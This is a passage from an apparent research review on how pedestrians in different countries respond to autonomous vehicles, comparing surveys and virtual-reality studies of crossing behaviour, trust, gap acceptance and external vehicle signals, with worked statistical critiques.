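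People also differ in how easily they make sense of new technology. Liu, Ouyang and Wu (2026), in *Exploring the Influence of Digital Competence on Older Pedestrians’ Engagement*, surveyed 750 pedestrians aged 60 and over in Wuhan, which has an unusually large network of test roads for AVs. They estimated each person's digital competence with item response theory, which accounts for some questions being harder than others. People who expected AVs to be easy to deal with found them more useful and liked them more, and these views were associated with a stronger intention to engage with AVs. Digital competence affected how people responded to AVs both with and without external signals.

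Two older people who see the same number of robotaxis pass on the same street may therefore learn different things from them. The survey collected all its data at one time, so it cannot show that better digital skills would raise receptivity. But it gives a reason to record these skills separately from exposure, especially when comparing an older population with Deb's sample of practised online workers.

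### Adjusting an average for local exposure

Reweighting is a simple way to estimate what an average would be if a different share of people had met an AV:

average = share exposed × score of exposed people + share not exposed × score of everyone else

All the scores in the following example are invented. Suppose that Americans who have met an AV on foot average 4.2 on the interaction subscale, and other Americans average 3.4. For two places with different exposure, the formula gives:

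40% exposed: 0.40 × 4.2 + 0.60 × 3.4 = 3.72

5% exposed: 0.05 × 4.2 + 0.95 × 3.4 = 3.44

The two places' average scores differ by 0.28 points, even though people with the same exposure score the same in both. If a local survey found a one-point difference, a difference in exposure of this size could explain only about a quarter of it.

The calculation fails if exposure has a different effect in the new place. Suppose unexposed people there also average 3.4, but the local AVs often stop across the crosswalk, so people who have encountered them score 0.3 lower. With 40% exposed, the average would be 3.4 − 0.40 × 0.3 = 3.28, not 3.72, so the adjustment would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

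It also fails if the exposed Americans were keener to begin with, as the people in the Greenwich trial seem to have been. Suppose that 0.6 of the 0.8-point gap already existed before anyone met an AV, so the encounters added only 0.2. In the place with 5% exposed, the average without any AVs would have been:

0.05 × 4.0 + 0.95 × 3.4 = 3.43

Suppose a second city has the same kind of people, but so many AVs that 40% of residents meet one regardless of how keen they are. The average there would be 3.43 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 3.51, only 0.07 points above the 3.44 in the place with 5% exposed. Simple reweighting predicts a difference of 0.28, four times as large.

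It is easy to make the same mistake with Pew's real figures. If 40% of a population had ridden in a driverless car, reweighting would predict that 0.40 × 40 + 0.60 × 5, or 19%, would be very comfortable doing so. But people who dislike the idea don't book a ride, so the 40% comfort rate among riders doesn't show how everyone else would feel after a trip. The share who have ridden is also a poor substitute for the share who have encountered an AV on foot, which is likely to be much higher in a city with many robotaxis. Offering free rides by lottery and surveying both winners and losers would give a fairer estimate of how a ride affects comfort.

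Hardly anyone in Deb's survey can have encountered an AV, so its averages are close to those of unexposed Americans in 2017. Rather than reweighting these results, a local team can more safely compare them with the answers of local people who have never encountered an AV, and report the exposed group separately. The years between the surveys would still matter, because even unexposed people have now heard much more about AVs. In a city where nearly everyone has encountered one, the few who haven't may be people who rarely go out on foot, and so a poor guide to how local pedestrians feel.

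## Checking the findings against pedestrian studies in other countries

In Deb's American survey, willingness to cross in front of an AV was higher among men, younger people, people who trust the technology and people who walk carelessly. Researchers in Australia and China have since looked for most of these patterns among local pedestrians. They mostly wrote their own questions instead of using the PRQF, so their results can confirm only the direction and rough size of an association.

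Most of the evidence comes from two surveys. In *Getting in the path of the robot*, Kaye, Li and colleagues (2021) surveyed 485 people living in Australia, recruited through a market research firm, social media and university mailing lists. Respondents rated statements such as "I intend to cross roads in front of fully AVs" from 1 to 7. Their average intention to cross was 4.26, just above neutral.

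Feng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the social-technological intersection*, showed 589 people in China videos of a car approaching a crossing without traffic lights. A description gave the car's speed and distance and whether it drove itself. In each of three scenes, respondents chose between staying put, crossing quickly and crossing at a normal pace. The sample was young, and 73% had been to college, compared with 19% of the Chinese population.

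### Men and younger people

In Australia, gender made almost no difference to intention. Its correlation with intention was only 0.05, in men's favour. With roughly equal numbers of men and women, a correlation converts into a gap in standard deviations, which makes different scales comparable:

gap = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 2 × 0.052 / √(1 − 0.052²) = 0.10

The American gap on Deb's interaction subscale was about 0.43. That subscale covers feelings about crossing more than intentions, so the Australians' confidence that they could cross is a closer match. The gap in their confidence was about 0.2, still only about half the American gap.

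The Chinese survey shows why a single score can mislead. Men were more likely than women both to stay put and to walk across at a normal pace, while women were more likely to hurry. Men's probability of making each of those two choices was about 2.5% above that of the whole sample. Men and women trusted AVs equally. Counting only how many men and women crossed would have hidden most of the differences in their behavior.

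Age has better support. In Australia its correlation with intention was −0.21, so someone 20 years older would score about 0.45 points lower. After Kaye and colleagues allowed for attitudes, confidence and other people's opinions, the difference shrank to about 0.18 points, which suggests that older people were less willing mainly because they held less favourable beliefs. The team reports that age no longer mattered at that stage, but it tested age in a block with four weaker characteristics. Taken alone, age still had a p-value of 0.017. (The average age itself is uncertain, since the text gives 35 and the table of results gives 39.)

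Chinese respondents aged 25 to 60 were more likely to wait than those under 25. People over 60 perceived more risk but were not significantly more likely to wait, though the sample included only 73 of them. Kaye and colleagues also cite a simulation experiment by Rad and colleagues (2020), in which people aged 18 to 40 crossed in front of an AV nearly twice as often as older participants, and gender made no difference. A designer outside America can therefore expect younger adults to be somewhat more willing to cross, but shouldn't count on a difference between men and women.

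### Trust, confidence and other people's opinions

Trust had the clearest effect in the Chinese survey. Feng and colleagues inferred each person's trust from two ratings, one of whether AVs are safe and one of whether they detect and avoid people crossing. People with high trust were 26% less likely to stay put than the full sample.

Some of the apparent effect of trust in AVs may just be general boldness. The statistical model gives trust the same effect whether the car in the video drove itself or had a human driver. A person who trusts AVs should be bolder in front of an AV in particular, and the model does not test for that. A wider gap between trusting and distrustful people when the car drives itself would be better evidence that trust itself matters.

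Kaye and colleagues measured perceived behavioural control, which Deb left out of the PRQF, but not trust. Perceived behavioural control was the best predictor of intention in a model based on the theory of planned behaviour, with a standardized coefficient of 0.39. Someone one standard deviation more confident about crossing scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on intention, other things being equal. Other people's opinions came next (0.32), followed by the respondent's own attitude (0.13). Together the three accounted for 46% of the variation in intention.

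The result for control agrees with the findings of Motamedi and colleagues, but it is less solid than it looks. One of the two statements measuring control asks whether the respondent is confident of being able to cross in front of AVs, which is close to asking whether she intends to. The other asks whether crossing is up to her. Their correlation is only 0.29, which for two statements gives a Cronbach's alpha of:

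2 × 0.291 / (1 + 0.291) = 0.45

Kaye and colleagues dropped one of Deb's statements about other people's opinions because keeping it gave an alpha of 0.44. By that standard, they should not have combined the two control statements either.

They dropped the reverse-scored statement that Gronier and colleagues wanted to reword, so it has now caused problems in both English and French. The two remaining statements about other people predicted intention well, which is a good reason to keep them in a local survey, even though Motamedi and colleagues left such statements out.

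Interest in new technology is also associated with intention to cross in Australia. Kaye and colleagues measured this interest with Deb's four questions and found a correlation of 0.29. The association disappeared once they controlled for attitudes, confidence and other people's opinions. They describe this as inconsistent with Deb's finding, but the two results are compatible because Deb did not control for these factors. People who like new technology may be more willing to cross because they feel more confident about crossing.

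An earlier survey of drivers, which Kaye and colleagues summarize, gives some idea of how well such models work in different countries. Intentions to use highly automated cars differed between Australia, France and Sweden, but the same three beliefs accounted for between 58% and 74% of the variation in intentions in each country. The drivers answered as future users, not pedestrians. Still, a model can predict intentions well in several countries even when average intentions differ between them.

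### Careless walkers

The link between risky walking and confidence has appeared in China but not among French speakers. In *Wait or cross?*, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of automated truck convoys and gave them Deb's questionnaire on pedestrian habits. On average, participants let about five gaps pass before accepting one of 5.35 seconds.

People who often broke traffic rules accepted smaller gaps, while considerate pedestrians waited for larger ones. Those who made more errors or behaved aggressively perceived less risk in crossing, as did people who trusted the trucks. This fits Deb's results for errors and aggression, and the Guangzhou experiment, where error-prone pedestrians trusted AVs more. However, the truck experiment did not include a convoy with human drivers, and people who take risks around automated trucks would probably take them around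 ordinary ones too.

This table sets these results beside the German and French ones from earlier surveys.

| American association | Kaye and colleagues, Australia | Feng and colleagues, China | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men are more receptive | Barely (gap of 0.10 standard deviations) | No simple gap | Yes in Germany; French speakers differed by gender |
| Younger people are more receptive | Yes, weakly (r = −0.21) | Yes, up to age 60 | Yes in Germany, no among French speakers |
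| Trust goes with willingness to cross | No data | Yes, strongly | Trust lowered perceived risk from trucks in China |
| Other people's approval goes with willingness | Yes (coefficient of 0.32) | No data | No data |
| Interest in technology goes with receptivity | Yes (r = 0.29) | No data | No data |
| Careless walkers are more confident | No data | No data | Yes in two Chinese studies, no among French speakers |

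### Whether people treat an AV differently from a human driver

All of these associations could hold even if pedestrians treated AVs exactly like other cars. Winter and colleagues compared the two directly and found that Americans tended to be less willing to cross in front of the driverless car. Researchers in other countries have reached different conclusions.

In the Chinese video survey, the odds of staying put rather than crossing quickly were a third lower when the car was an AV. The odds of crossing at a normal pace rather than quickly also fell by about a third, but that drop could be due to chance. Overall, people stayed put in 74% of scenes, crossed quickly in 18% and crossed at a normal pace in 8%. If those had been the shares for human-driven cars, the model would imply at most a shift to about 68% staying put, 25% crossing quickly and 8% crossing at a normal pace for AVs.

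Distance mattered far more. Each extra metre lowered the log odds of staying put by 0.071, so the effect of the car being an AV (0.407) was equivalent to:

0.407 / 0.071 = about 6 metres of extra distance

Feng and colleagues conclude that AVs make pedestrians more willing to cross. This is true in the narrow sense that more of them crossed, but the extra crossers were hurrying, which doesn't suggest that they felt at ease. The survey also covered only nine of the 36 possible combinations of speed, distance, type of car and surveillance camera, so an effect of two features together can appear in the model as an effect of one.

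Other results are mixed. According to Feng and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found that Australians were significantly more willing to cross in front of AVs than in front of human-driven cars. That survey appeared only a year after the one by Kaye and colleagues, so anyone counting the two as separate evidence should first check that they had different respondents. Feng and colleagues also report a British study by Velasco and colleagues (2021), in which the type of car made no significant difference to people's intention to cross, but those who recognized the car as an AV generally had lower intentions. In an experiment with 61 young adults in China, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (*Not all explicit cues help communicate*, 2024) found that decisions depended mainly on how the car moved, and that labelling it as self-driving made no difference.

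One possible explanation is that people compare the AV with the drivers they know. Suppose pedestrians everywhere believe an AV would stop for them 80 times in 100. The AV would seem worse than human drivers in a town where they stop 95 times in 100, but much better in a town where they stop 30 times in 100. The same trust in AVs would then make people warier in the first town and bolder in the second.

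This is still a guess, because none of these teams recorded how often respondents thought local drivers would stop. The Chinese survey offers a weak test. Some Chinese crossings have cameras that catch drivers who fail to yield, so a camera should make people expect human drivers to stop. Showing a camera in the videos had no significant effect on respondents' choices, but they may not have thought about what it was for. In an earlier study that Feng and colleagues cite, few pedestrians noticed such cameras while crossing.

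### A low opinion that nobody measured

Wang and colleagues state in the abstract of their 2020 review that Chinese pedestrians "do not accept AVs well". Yet China had a net score of +39 in the Ipsos poll on riding in self-driving cars. These findings may differ because people can like riding in AVs and still fear crossing in front of them.

The explanation fails because Wang and colleagues never measured Chinese pedestrians' attitudes. They inferred them from the scarcity of research and AV tests in China. Waymo and Cruise are American companies, so their absence from China is little evidence of what Chinese companies were testing.

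Their rating system made the inference look firmer. They graded each topic "excellent", "OK" or "bad", and defined "bad" as covering both a poor state of research and poor adaptability to China. A shortage of studies could therefore contribute to a "bad" grade for receptivity. The abstract restated this grade as a claim about what pedestrians accept.

The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the team's own expectation that Chinese pedestrians will learn to walk out in front of AVs, since anyone who does that is highly receptive to them.

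In later data, Feng's respondents gave an average of 3.78 out of 7 for whether AVs are safe and 3.67 for trusting them to detect people crossing and avoid a collision, both slightly below neutral. If people in China admired AVs in general but feared them when crossing the street, we would expect the second score to be well below the first, but the two are close. Neither question mentions riding, however, so a proper test would have to ask the same people about both riding and crossing.

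The American respondents in Deb's survey seem to have been more trusting, with 66% agreeing that AVs detect pedestrians correctly, but they had just read a favourable description of the sensors. The Chinese figures show that trust can be very moderate, even in a young and educated sample, in a country where a national poll found enthusiasm about riding in AVs. They don't show that Chinese pedestrians are less receptive than Americans.

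### Red lights and gaps in traffic

Pedestrians' habits at ordinary crossings are easier to observe than their attitudes to AVs, and these habits affect what they expect an AV to do. People who regularly cross against a red light have learned that drivers brake for them, and will probably expect AVs to do so at least as reliably. Those who always wait for the green light have had less chance to learn that drivers will brake.

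Wang and colleagues describe crossing on red as so common in China that people call it the Chinese style of crossing the road. In a report on 31,649 pedestrians in Changsha, 18.5% would cross on red. In Yulin, the share was 23.3% for people on their own and 29.8% for people in groups.

German figures overlap with these. *Pedestrian Behavior in Japan and Germany*, by Hell, Sprenger and colleagues, collects studies in which between 5.8% and 39% of German pedestrians broke the rules, compared with 2% to 7% in Japan. The German range is wide partly because rule-breaking depends heavily on the type of crossing. Where people had to cross twice with an island in between, 3.1% broke the rules on the first half and 39% on the second. A company that measured compliance at one kind of junction could easily mistake an effect of the junction for a national trait.

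Penalties for crossing on red also differ. A German pedestrian risks a fine of 5 to 10 euros, while a Japanese pedestrian risks about 160 euros and possible criminal charges. Hell and colleagues think the penalties have only a minor effect and give more weight to Japanese culture, which they describe as more collectivist and less tolerant of uncertainty. They had no study that directly compared the two countries, so the relative importance of law, street design and culture is unclear.

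The review found an even larger difference in the gap between cars that pedestrians consider safe, which was 16 seconds in Japan and 5 to 6 seconds in Germany on roads with a speed limit of 50 km/h. The Japanese figure comes from a study that also observed French pedestrians, who needed 9 seconds. Elsewhere in the review, Hell and colleagues assumed that northern French and German pedestrians behave alike and used French results where German ones were missing. The difference between the French and German gaps in their own review casts some doubt on that assumption.

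Walking speed matters to an AV because it has to predict when the road will be clear. Japanese pedestrian lights flash green before turning red, and people speed up in response, from 1–2 metres per second in the first half of the crossing to 2.5–3.5 in the second. Germans have no flashing phase and mostly keep a steady 1.2 to 1.7. For the last 5 metres of a road, that could mean:

Japan: 5 / 3.0 = 1.7 seconds

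Germany: 5 / 1.4 = 3.6 seconds

Software that had learned only from Japanese crossings might therefore expect a German to be out of the way almost two seconds too soon.

### The same virtual street in Saarbrücken and Tokyo

Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, analysed a virtual-reality experiment that removed the differences in streets and signals. In it, 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo each physically walked across the same simulated two-lane road 60 times. The cars drove at 30 km/h and stopped only at a zebra crossing. The experimenters did not present the cars as AVs, so the results are about crossing in general.

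On this shared street, the median gap that people accepted when crossing alone was 6.5 seconds in both countries. The threefold difference in the review did not appear, partly because the study offered only gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds, so nobody could wait for a gap of 16 seconds.

Smaller differences remained. People in Tokyo waited longer before crossing, with a median of 12.7 seconds against 9.5 in Germany, and let more gaps pass. After letting more than five go by, they accepted gaps averaging around 6 seconds, compared with about 5.6 in Germany. The gaps Germans accepted also varied more, with the middle half spanning 3 seconds, against 2 in Japan. Median walking speeds were almost the same, at 1.43 metres per second in Germany and 1.48 in Japan, which suggests that the flashing green light causes much of the rush on real Japanese crossings.

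Zhang and colleagues then trained models to predict which gap a person would accept, using information such as how long the person had waited and how many gaps they had let pass. When trained and tested on data from the same country, the best model's predictions were off by an average of 1.08 seconds for Germans and 1.03 seconds for Japanese. The team also tested whether a model trained on one country's data could predict which gaps people accepted in the other.

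Neural networks transferred best between Germany and Japan for predicting which gap in traffic a pedestrian would take. In both countries, they relied mainly on the number of gaps the pedestrian had let pass, the largest of those gaps, and how long the pedestrian had waited. Simpler models gave more weight to the far lane in Germany and to the near lane in Japan. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, worked best for predicting the path people took across the road.

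The best of several models may still be too inaccurate for use in a car. Half of the Japanese choices lay within a 2-second range, so a constant guess of 6.5 seconds would be off by only about 1.0 to 1.2 seconds on average, depending on how the other half were spread. The trained models hardly improved on that. Because the median was the same in both countries, the constant guess would also transfer well. The German data are a harder test, since a constant guess there would be off by roughly 1.5 to 1.8 seconds.

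The team also grouped similar cases before training, without regard to nationality, and this improved predictions of both gaps and paths. For a company with data from several countries, a pedestrian's behaviour at the kerb may therefore be more useful than the country she is in.

### Following other people across

If one confident person steps in front of an AV on a busy street and five cautious people follow, their individual receptivity scores would have predicted their behavior poorly.

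Hell and colleagues report that other people waiting at a red light reduced violations by up to 70% in Japan and by 37% in France. Japanese pedestrians were also half as likely as French pedestrians to be influenced by someone who had started to cross. On a virtual street, where groups of one to three virtual pedestrians sometimes crossed in a risky 4-second gap, most Japanese participants ignored them but a minority followed. The median gap that Germans accepted fell from 6.5 seconds to 5.5, while the Japanese median did not change. However, the shortest quarter of the gaps that Japanese participants accepted shifted from 5.5 seconds or less to 4.5 or less, a larger drop than the half-second among Germans.

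Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, repeated this kind of experiment with an AV. They put 15 people in Alcalá de Henares, Spain, and 15 in Sydney at the same virtual crosswalk with four virtual pedestrians. Each participant turned to face the road when the AV was 30 metres away, and crossed when it seemed safe. The virtual pedestrians either waited until the AV had stopped, started crossing late in its braking, or walked out while it was still 25 metres away.

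The AV's behaviour also varied. It approached at 18 km/h and braked gently, at 30 km/h and braked hard, or at 30 km/h and braked too gently to stop in time. The speeds and braking rates imply that it would have needed about 19 metres to stop in the third case, compared with 7 metres in the other two.

The team measured how far away the AV was when the participant entered its lane. A longer distance means the participant entered earlier, with less evidence that the car would stop. Spaniards entered significantly earlier than Australians in six of the nine combinations, at the 90% confidence level. That is more than chance would usually produce in nine independent tests, but these tests all involved the same 30 people, so a few unusually bold Spaniards could have affected every result.

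The Spaniards stepped out earlier when their companions were daring, even when the AV was not going to stop. Daring companions had this effect on the Australians only when the car braked gently. But when the team asked participants how much the others had influenced them, the Australians mostly reported more influence than the Spaniards did. A questionnaire alone would have suggested that the Sydney group was more easily influenced to take risks.

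In both cities, participants entered the lane at a longer distance from the gently braking car than from the one that braked hard. The cars' speeds explain some of this difference, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that responses to driving style transfer between countries. Two seconds after the participant turned round, a car travelling at 18 km/h would still be 20 metres away, and one at 30 km/h would be about 13 metres away. Someone who always set off after two seconds, regardless of how the car braked, would show the same pattern.

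The comparison between countries has other weaknesses. The Spaniards and Australians wore different headset models, which could have changed how far away the car seemed. Australians drive on the left and Spaniards on the right, so if the car came from the same side in both cities, one group was watching traffic from an unfamiliar direction.

Nine of the 15 people in Sydney were of Asian origin. Martín Serrano and colleagues take their results as support for the idea that pedestrians of Asian origin are more cautious than those of European origin. The Sydney group's caution could come from ancestry, in which case the result doesn't apply to Australians in general, or from life in Australia, in which case it doesn't support a claim about Asian origin. Comparing the nine with the other six could in principle separate these explanations, but the groups are too small.

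## Testing vehicle signals in more than one country

When an AV brakes, pedestrians can see that it is about to stop, but often not until it is close. Designers add external interfaces to tell them sooner and more clearly. American participants liked these signals a great deal when Deb tested them in virtual reality. Whether the signals would help in another country depends on how well people there understand them and how well they can already tell what the car will do without them.

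### Thirty people on a virtual street in Mississippi

Deb recruited 17 men and 13 women from Mississippi State University and the surrounding community. Wearing headsets, they physically walked across a 5.5-metre crosswalk after an AV approached from the right and stopped. The AV combined one of four visual options (nothing, a smile, the flashing word "braking" or a row of walking figures) with one of four audio options (silence, a beep, music or the announcement "safe to cross"). Everyone crossed twice with each of the 16 combinations and rated them all from 1 to 7.

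| Image | No sound | Beep | Music | Spoken message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.97 | 4.50 | 3.90 | 5.83 |
| Smile | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.60 | 5.33 |
| "Braking" | 5.47 | 5.57 | 5.13 | 6.00 |
| Walking figures | 5.80 | 5.93 | 5.53 | 6.47 |

The walking figures and the spoken message each raised the rating by almost four points on their own, but combining them added only about 0.65 more. The smile did worst of the three images because participants couldn't tell from it what the car would do. Adding it to the spoken message lowered the rating from 5.83 to 5.33.

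Participants gave the car with no signal a rating of 1.97 after encountering 15 better-equipped versions of it, so the rating partly reflects how much they missed the extra features. People who had only encountered plain AVs might rate one much higher.

People's behaviour on the crosswalk changed far less than their ratings. Average crossing times ranged from 2.61 to 3.11 seconds, and the top-rated combination saved only 0.2 seconds compared with no signal. Neither waiting time nor walking speed changed significantly. The car stopped on all 32 crossings, so participants soon had little need of a signal, and none could make the most dangerous mistake of stepping out in front of a car that isn't stopping.

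Participants were more comfortable crossing in front of AVs after the session than before. Deb credits the signals, but 32 safe stops in a row might reassure people even without signals.

Women rated the combinations higher than men did (5.43 against 4.81), although women in Deb's survey had been less willing to cross. If the difference in ratings is real, signals might narrow the gap in willingness to cross. However, Deb's test treats the 480 ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes the result look far more certain than it is.

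Half of the winning combination is an English phrase, and the second-best image is an English word. The walking figures need no translation. A company could translate the phrase and the word, but it would then have a new signal to test.

### The same simulator in California, Mannheim and Shanghai

Researchers using BMW's pedestrian simulator gave 82 adults in Mountain View, Mannheim and Shanghai a task they could get wrong, and reported the results in 2019.

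Each participant stood at the edge of a virtual street or parking lot while an AV approached from the left at about 40 km/h. Participants pressed a button as soon as they understood whether the car would yield or drive past. The scene then froze, and they told the experimenter which they expected and how certain they were. The car yielded in nine of the 15 trials and drove past in the other six. The yielding trials took place at a zebra crossing, on a street without one and in a parking lot. The car never drove past at the zebra crossing, because that would have broken the law.

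The AV had either no signal, an icon behind the windscreen, or a light band on its body. The icon showed a car at a stop line when the AV was yielding and an open hand when it wasn't. The light band pulsed slowly when the AV was yielding and rapidly when it was driving past. Both signals came from Germany. They were both white so that colour would not draw more attention to one than to the other.

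When the car was yielding, the light band raised the share of correct answers from 59% to 87% in the United States and from 64% to 86% in Germany. In China, signals did not significantly change accuracy, but people answered faster with them. Overall, the icon did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three countries.

When the car was not yielding, the signals led more participants to misjudge what it would do. Without a signal, at least 93% of participants in each country correctly expected the car to drive past. The icon raised the share of Americans who wrongly expected the car to stop from 7% to 31%, and the light band raised the share of Germans who made the same error from 3% to 17%.

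Mistaking a passing car for a stopping one is more dangerous than the reverse, because the pedestrian could walk into its path instead of just losing a few seconds. The team therefore recommends showing a signal only when the car is already doing something safe, such as yielding. Nobody in the simulator had to step off the kerb, so some who misread the car might still have hesitated on a real street.

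The timing of the signals may explain part of both results. They came on when the car was 40 metres away, but a yielding car did not brake until it was 20 metres away. People with a signal therefore had a head start of:

20 metres / 11.1 metres per second = 1.8 seconds

Without a signal, anyone who pressed the button during that time was guessing. A car that braked earlier might therefore provide some of the light band's benefit without any lights. When the car was passing, people who answered as soon as the signal appeared had to interpret an unfamiliar pulse or hand, while people without a signal could wait and see that the car kept its speed. Americans, however, answered faster when a passing car carried a signal.

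### Whether the light band failed in Shanghai

The team analysed each country separately, so it never tested whether the light band helped American or German participants more than Chinese ones. The same true effect can easily be statistically significant in one group and not in another, especially if the second group is smaller. The test statistics imply that the Chinese group had about 22 people, against about 30 in each of the others.

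A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The German gain of 22 points has a test statistic (F) of 6.35, which implies a standard error of:

22 / √6.35 = 8.7 points

If Chinese answers varied as much as German ones, the standard error with 22 people would be:

8.7 × √(30 / 22) = 10.2 points

Suppose that the light band made no difference at all to the Chinese answers. The German gain would then exceed the Chinese one by:

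22 ± 1.96 × √(8.7² + 10.2²) = 22 ± 26 points

This range includes zero. The same calculation for the American gain gives 28 ± 25 points, which barely excludes zero. So even finding no gain from the light band in Shanghai would be weak evidence that the countries differ.

In the trials with passing cars, the light band lowered German accuracy by 14 points, which was significant. Chinese accuracy fell by at least as much, from 97% without a signal to 82% with the light band and 80% with the icon, but neither drop was significant on its own. Here too, anyone who read only the significance tests would conclude that signals mislead Germans but not the Chinese, even though the percentages are nearly the same.

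The streets differed too. Only the American zebra crossing had a traffic guard, who stood ready to stop the car. That crossing was also the only scene in which the icon helped Americans. The guard might have prompted people to read an unclear icon as "stopping".

The light band may still have worked less well in Shanghai. In interviews afterwards, Chinese participants said they had taken the slow pulse for a warning or even decoration. The team also suggests that people who rarely see drivers give way may not expect an AV to do so, whatever its lights show. Signals may also be more useful in some Chinese settings than in others. Without a signal, Chinese participants understood the yielding car best at the zebra crossing and worst in the parking lot, but with one they did about equally well in every setting.

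In *Teaching Cars How to Speak Human*, Wesseling (2025) cites this experiment and a German-Chinese study by Lanzer and colleagues (2020) to argue that a signal that works in one culture may not work in another. That warning is sensible, but the BMW simulator results do not show that light bands fail in China.

### Comparing Germans and Chinese directly

Wesseling tested for differences between countries by analyzing the answers from both together. In the first of two virtual-reality experiments, 30 people in the Chinese group and 29 in the German group crossed the road in front of a yielding AV with various signals. The table shows how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that each version of the car communicated "in an intuitive manner".

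| Signal | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Walking figure | 6.13 | 6.11 |
| Face that begins to smile | 6.20 | 5.37 |
| Coloured lights | 5.90 | 4.93 |
| Falling tones | 5.53 | 3.67 |
| Rising tones | 5.37 | 3.59 |
| White lights | 5.07 | 2.19 |
| No signal | 4.97 | 1.85 |

The effect of the signals differed significantly between the countries in an analysis that covered participants as both pedestrians and drivers. Among pedestrians, the walking figure raised the rating by 4.26 points in Germany but only 1.16 in China. Both groups rated the walking figure almost identically, but German pedestrians rated the car with no signal much lower than Chinese pedestrians did.

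Chinese pedestrians may have found the braking car easy enough to understand without a signal. They may also have been less willing to criticize, a possibility Wesseling raises. Someone who rates the car without a signal 5 can rate a signal only two points higher, compared with five points for someone who starts at 2. The statement "this concept communicates in an intuitive manner" is also hard to interpret for a car with no signal, and Germans and Chinese may have understood it differently.

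Rankings avoid much of this problem, because nobody can rank everything first. Wesseling's second experiment included one. It had 77 participants, with the Chinese on a virtual street in Beijing and the Germans on one in Berlin. They tried five designs, both as pedestrians and as drivers, and then ranked them along with the plain car. (Drivers saw an arrow instead of the walking figure, and curved lane lines instead of crosswalk stripes.)

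| Design | Average rank, China | Average rank, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Walking figure | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| Crosswalk stripes | 2.08 | 2.00 |
| Eyes and a mouth | 2.70 | 3.39 |
| Cluster of moving dots | 4.10 | 4.89 |
| Simple moving light | 4.33 | 4.11 |
| No signal | 5.92 | 5.11 |

In both countries, the top three designs came in the same order and the plain car came last. Its average rank in China was 5.92, which means that nearly every Chinese participant put it last. (The dissertation also gives this figure as 5.59, but the six average ranks must add up to 21, which fits 5.92.) In the first experiment, Chinese participants had seemed to need signals less than German participants. The ranking suggests that they wanted one at least as much, so the earlier difference may be due in large part to how people used the rating scale.

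In the second experiment, women made up about half of the Chinese group but only 5 of the 42 Germans, which weakens the comparison. Deb's ratings are slight evidence that women value signals more than men do. If they do, a more balanced German group might have valued the signals more.

Wesseling also recorded how long pedestrians kept their heads turned towards the car. They looked at it for about as long when it showed the walking figure (6.05 seconds) as when it had no signal (5.97 seconds). They looked significantly longer when it showed the crosswalk stripes (6.50 seconds) or the simple moving light (6.78 seconds). These effects did not differ significantly between the countries.

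A pedestrian who spends longer looking at one car may miss another. Wesseling's street had other traffic, but each participant had to deal with only one AV. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) addresses the harder case of multi-lane streets, where a signal that the car in the near lane will yield doesn't guarantee that the car in the next lane will stop. It uses eye tracking in virtual reality to investigate how signals interfere with pedestrians' behaviour.

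Results from a separate team support the preference for a walking figure over a face. Joisten, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Automated Vehicles and Pedestrian Groups*, showed videos to 126 German and 79 Chinese participants. In both countries, the walking figure had more consistent effects than the smile on willingness to cross and on trust. Deb's American participants had also rated the figure above the smile. Wesseling's Chinese pedestrians, however, rated the face and the figure about equally. A company choosing between the two could use the figure fairly safely in all three countries, but the face would be risky outside China.

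Joisten and colleagues also varied the number of pedestrians waiting to cross. Group size had no overall effect on willingness to cross or on trust, but participants' comments suggested that it did affect how they communicated with the car.

### Trusting the light more than the car

Oehl, Nordhoff and colleagues covered more countries than anyone else in *Highly Automated Vehicles’ Implicitly and Explicitly Communicated Intents to Interact with Pedestrians*, which repeated earlier experiments from Germany, Japan and Singapore with Dutch and British samples. The Japanese experiment appears to come from *Investigating Implicit and Explicit Communication of Highly Automated Vehicles in Japan* (Lau, Lee and colleagues, 2024). The Dutch and British participants saw AVs online that either yielded or did not. Each AV had a light band that signalled its intention, a light band that never changed,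 or no light band.

The results were similar in all five countries. A light band that signalled the car's intention made people more willing to cross and made them feel safer than an unchanging band or no band. But when the lights and the car's movement contradicted each other, participants relied on the lights to a potentially dangerous degree, though this reliance varied slightly between the national samples.

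In the BMW simulator, people misread a correct signal on a passing car, whereas Oehl and colleagues found that people believed a signal that was wrong. Better design could reduce the misreading, but it might also make people more likely to believe a wrong signal, because pedestrians have less reason to check a car's speed when its signal clearly indicates that it will stop. A company would need to make sure that the lights can't show that the car will stop when it won't.

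This is the best evidence so far that a benefit of light bands and an accompanying danger both transfer between countries. It doesn't settle the argument about Shanghai, because neither China nor the United States was among the five countries. Participants also only reported how willing they would be to cross, without actually walking.

### Colour, words and who is being addressed

In the experiments above, people judged finished designs. Wesseling had earlier asked 710 people in China, Germany and the United States about seven kinds of technology, using videos of an AV at a crosswalk and at a junction. Respondents in all three countries found a display on the car the easiest to use. The next easiest were lights built into the road and augmented reality, which overlays images on a person's view of the street. Neither would help a company that controls only its own cars. Making the car lean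 visibly as it braked ranked last.

Chinese respondents again gave higher ratings overall, averaging 5.37 out of 7 for ease of use, compared with 4.27 in the United States and 3.50 in Germany. The order of preference within each country is more informative. Americans and Germans clearly favoured the display for urgent warnings, while Chinese respondents rated it about the same as road lights, augmented reality and a directed beam of sound.

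Colour seems to matter in both China and Germany. In Wesseling's first virtual-reality experiment, coloured lights scored 2.74 points higher than white ones among German pedestrians and 0.83 points higher among Chinese ones. The BMW simulator's light band was white, so a coloured version might have done better in Shanghai. But green can be ambiguous, because it could mean either that the pedestrian may cross or that the car is about to move.

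Wesseling left text out of the virtual-reality tests because it excludes people who don't know the language, have dyslexia or can't read well. That choice seems right for a signal meant for several countries. It is less obvious within one country, since in Mississippi the word "braking" did nearly as well as the walking figures.

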